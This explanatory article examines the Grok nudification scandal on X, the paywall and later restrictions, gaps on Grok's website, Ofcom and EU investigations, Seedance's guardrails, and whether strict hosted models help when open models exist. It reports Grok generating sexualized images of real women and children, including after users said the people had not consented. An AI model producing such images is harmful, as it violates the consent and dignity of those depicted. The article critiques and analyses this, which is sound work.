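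On January 9, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, who could still use it to undress people in images. On January 14, it announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. DW quotes X's safety team as saying that this applied to everyone, including subscribers. Neither restriction applied the same rules everywhere Grok was available.

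| | Grok's account on X | Grok's website and app |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Posted publicly | Private unless the user shares them |
| Access before January 9 | Any X user | Free, with no login on the website |
| January 9 | Paying subscribers only | No change |
| January 14 | No edits of real people into revealing clothing | Such edits blocked only in countries where they are illegal |

Grok's website and app could produce much more explicit material than its account on X, including full nudity and sexual acts. A CIR employee uploaded a childhood photo to the website and got back a picture of themselves as a child in a bikini. On X, Conger and colleagues found that Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis after January 14 but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

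App stores also treated similar apps differently. Engadget reported in January that Apple and Google had removed similar "nudifying" apps by other developers but kept Grok, despite an open letter from 28 women's groups and other nonprofits.

### Is payment a safeguard?

Critics called the paywall on Grok's image generation "insulting" and "not effective" (Nolan, 2026, *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*). Jonathan Lewis, who runs X in Britain, said it added an extra layer of protection because X can identify subscribers and hold them accountable (Campaign Asia, *X removes Grok undressing feature following backlash*).

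A paywall can reduce the number of abusive images. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22% of Grok's images on X before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. Suppose Grok made 1,000 images an hour before the paywall, and half showed people in minimal attire. If verified users kept making images as before and nobody else subscribed, 220 images an hour would remain, about 110 of them showing people in minimal attire. By January 13 and 14, the share showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, which would leave fewer than 22. On these assumptions, the paywall removes 390 of the 500 such images, and better filtering removes most of the rest.

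But charging for the remaining pictures doesn't help the women in them. A paywall restricts access and can't replace a consent check, because a user's payment doesn't show that the women consented. It also gives the company a reason to keep its abusive customers, who now bring in revenue.

CIR criticized X for monetizing abuse, but it also gave the best argument for requiring payment. Subscribers have to provide billing details, which make it harder to return under a new name after a ban and which the company can give to the police where appropriate. Cryptocurrency weakens this advantage, though probably not for casual users. The argument also depends on the company banning people who abuse the tool.

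Requiring payment should also deter some kinds of misuse more than others. Many of Grok's users were copying each other's prompts, perhaps as a cruel joke, and a fee and a traceable card would deter many of them. A scammer who expects to make $5,000 from a cloned voice won't be put off by $19 a month.

### What the regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 12, two days before X imposed wider restrictions. Britain and the EU opened investigations that month and had not decided either by early December. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Ofcom, 2026).

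Ofcom is investigating whether X did enough to protect people in Britain from illegal material, including intimate images made without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026), dated February 3, explained that the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. Three days later, it became a crime in Britain to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one. A user could then break the law by asking Grok's website for such an image, but Ofcom had no power to make the website refuse.

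One reason to treat X more strictly is that a picture posted under a woman's own photo, where her followers will see it, hurts her more than one that stays on a stranger's phone. But the stranger can post that picture online a minute later.

In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok with their own accounts and devices, which Digital Policy Alert lists as a "behavioural audit". On October 14, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom had discovered that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X. After X fixed the problem, Ofcom set aside the questions about children's access without making findings. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, the step before a final decision, but promised another update before the end of the year. Covering that announcement, The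 News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok made sexualized images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

The EU's case, which opened on January 26, concerns what X did before it deployed Grok. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), one question is whether X should have submitted a special risk assessment before adding Grok's features. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and had called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them.

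Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely related to it, so X had no right to leave it out. In January, AI Forensics thought that Grok's website and app fell outside the Act, which would let xAI keep offering a harmful capability there while regulators pressed X. The EU's new ban on nudification tools should narrow this gap because it applies to the AI system wherever people use it. Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help much if regulators don't enforce existing ones.

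*Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research* (Gilmour, 2026) reported that 29 of the 101 sexualized images of children in the CCDH's sample were still on X on January 15. In June, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described a WIRED investigation that found Grok still hosted explicit deepfakes of prominent women. xAI then removed the ones WIRED had found.

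### Seedance and the film studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, strengthened the safeguards on its Seedance video platform in 2026, after Seedance 2.0 videos with copyrighted characters and the likenesses of well-known actors led to a dispute with the Motion Picture Association (MPA) and its member studios. ByteDance promised to better protect copyrighted works and likenesses. By August, according to TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the MPA said that the company had listened to its feedback and added new guardrails.

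ByteDance added the extra safeguards to Seedance 2.0 after organizations with legal teams objected, which suggests that it was responding to legal pressure. Its engineers knew how realistic the model was before release, so if ByteDance had based its safeguards on realism, it would have added them at launch. OpenAI did this with Sora 2, blocking uploads of photorealistic people from the first day.

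Realism could still have contributed indirectly by making a dispute more likely, since studios have more to fear from a scene that could pass for their own film than from a blurry imitation. But copyright doesn't depend on realism, and a studio can also object to an unauthorized cartoon of its character. Lawsuits also don't protect everyone equally. A film star has a studio, an agent and perhaps a union, while a teenager whose classmate animates her photo has none of these. A developer that waits for complaints from powerful organizations may never hear about her.

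### Openly released models

All of these companies could change their products after complaints. A developer that publishes a model's weights mostly cannot change the model afterwards, and users can remove most of its safeguards. Developers of hosted models often face, and sometimes use, the argument that there is little reason to make a hosted model strict if anyone can download a similar one with no safeguards.

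The answer depends partly on how far open models lag behind hosted ones. Public leaderboards usually measure this by asking people which of two outputs from the same prompt they prefer. The votes are converted into Elo ratings, as in chess, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of these comparisons. But people often prefer the more beautiful picture, while a forger may want an ugly one that looks like a phone snapshot. The votes also don't measure how well a model copies a particular face. A model rated 100 points lower might therefore be much less useful to an advertising agency but just as useful to a blackmailer.

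A more useful measure is whether the open model is good enough to cause the harm in question. Tools for making sexual deepfakes reached that point years ago. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 individuals at its peak in 2023, before OpenAI announced Sora. Gedye acknowledged that open-source voice-cloning software complicates matters. The lag probably matters most for newer kinds of fraud, such as live video-call scams.

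Even when an open model is good enough, a strict hosted model can prevent harm if most people don't bother to switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask a hosted generator for a sexual image of someone they know, and its filters stop 950 of them.

| Share of blocked users who succeed with an open model | Images from the hosted model | Images from open models | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
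| 10% | 50 | 95 | 145 |
| 50% | 50 | 475 | 525 |
| 90% | 50 | 855 | 905 |

The filters look equally good to the hosted developer in every row, but they prevent 855 images in the first row and only 95 in the last. The difference depends on how easy the open model is to find and use. The first row may be realistic if the model needs a powerful graphics card and an afternoon of reading instructions, and the last may be realistic if somebody has already built the model into a free app.

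Grok is the best evidence that many people don't switch to another tool when one is restricted. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, yet nothing on this scale had happened in public before X put one under every photo. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told Conger and colleagues that earlier tools had "never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". When X tightened its rules, the number of these images on X fell quickly. Some of the abuse may have moved to Grok's website, where fewer people could count it, so the fall on X may overstate how much abuse stopped.

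Substitutes are also getting easier to find. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that AI-generated sexual images on the platform go well beyond Grok, and quotes a post asking readers whether they had ever wanted to see a neighbor "without clothes". Someone Grok refuses might come across another tool in the same feed.

The case for looser safeguards on hosted models is strongest when a restriction heavily burdens honest users and barely slows down anyone else. A filter that blocks most satire of politicians might send satirists to open models, which keep no logs and whose output often has no watermark. If one of them makes something illegal, investigators have less evidence than they would from a hosted service. By this reasoning, a developer should be cautious about broad bans but has little excuse for skipping a consent check, which takes someone cloning their own voice about a minute.

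Gedye still thinks it's worth pressing American companies to do better. People without technical skills find these companies' products first, and a year's delay before an equally good open model appears gives banks and schools time to prepare. Also, if every hosted developer relaxes its rules to compete with open models, abusers can use hosted models and avoid the inconvenience of open ones.

Rules that apply only to hosted services could also encourage companies to publish their weights. A developer that didn't want to run consent checks could release its voice cloner openly and leave the checks to whoever downloaded it. To prevent this, a regulator would have to set conditions that apply before publication, when the developer can still filter the training data or withhold the most easily abused version. The regulator would also have to decide how hard a safeguard must be to remove, because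 a filter that users can disable by deleting one line of code offers little protection.
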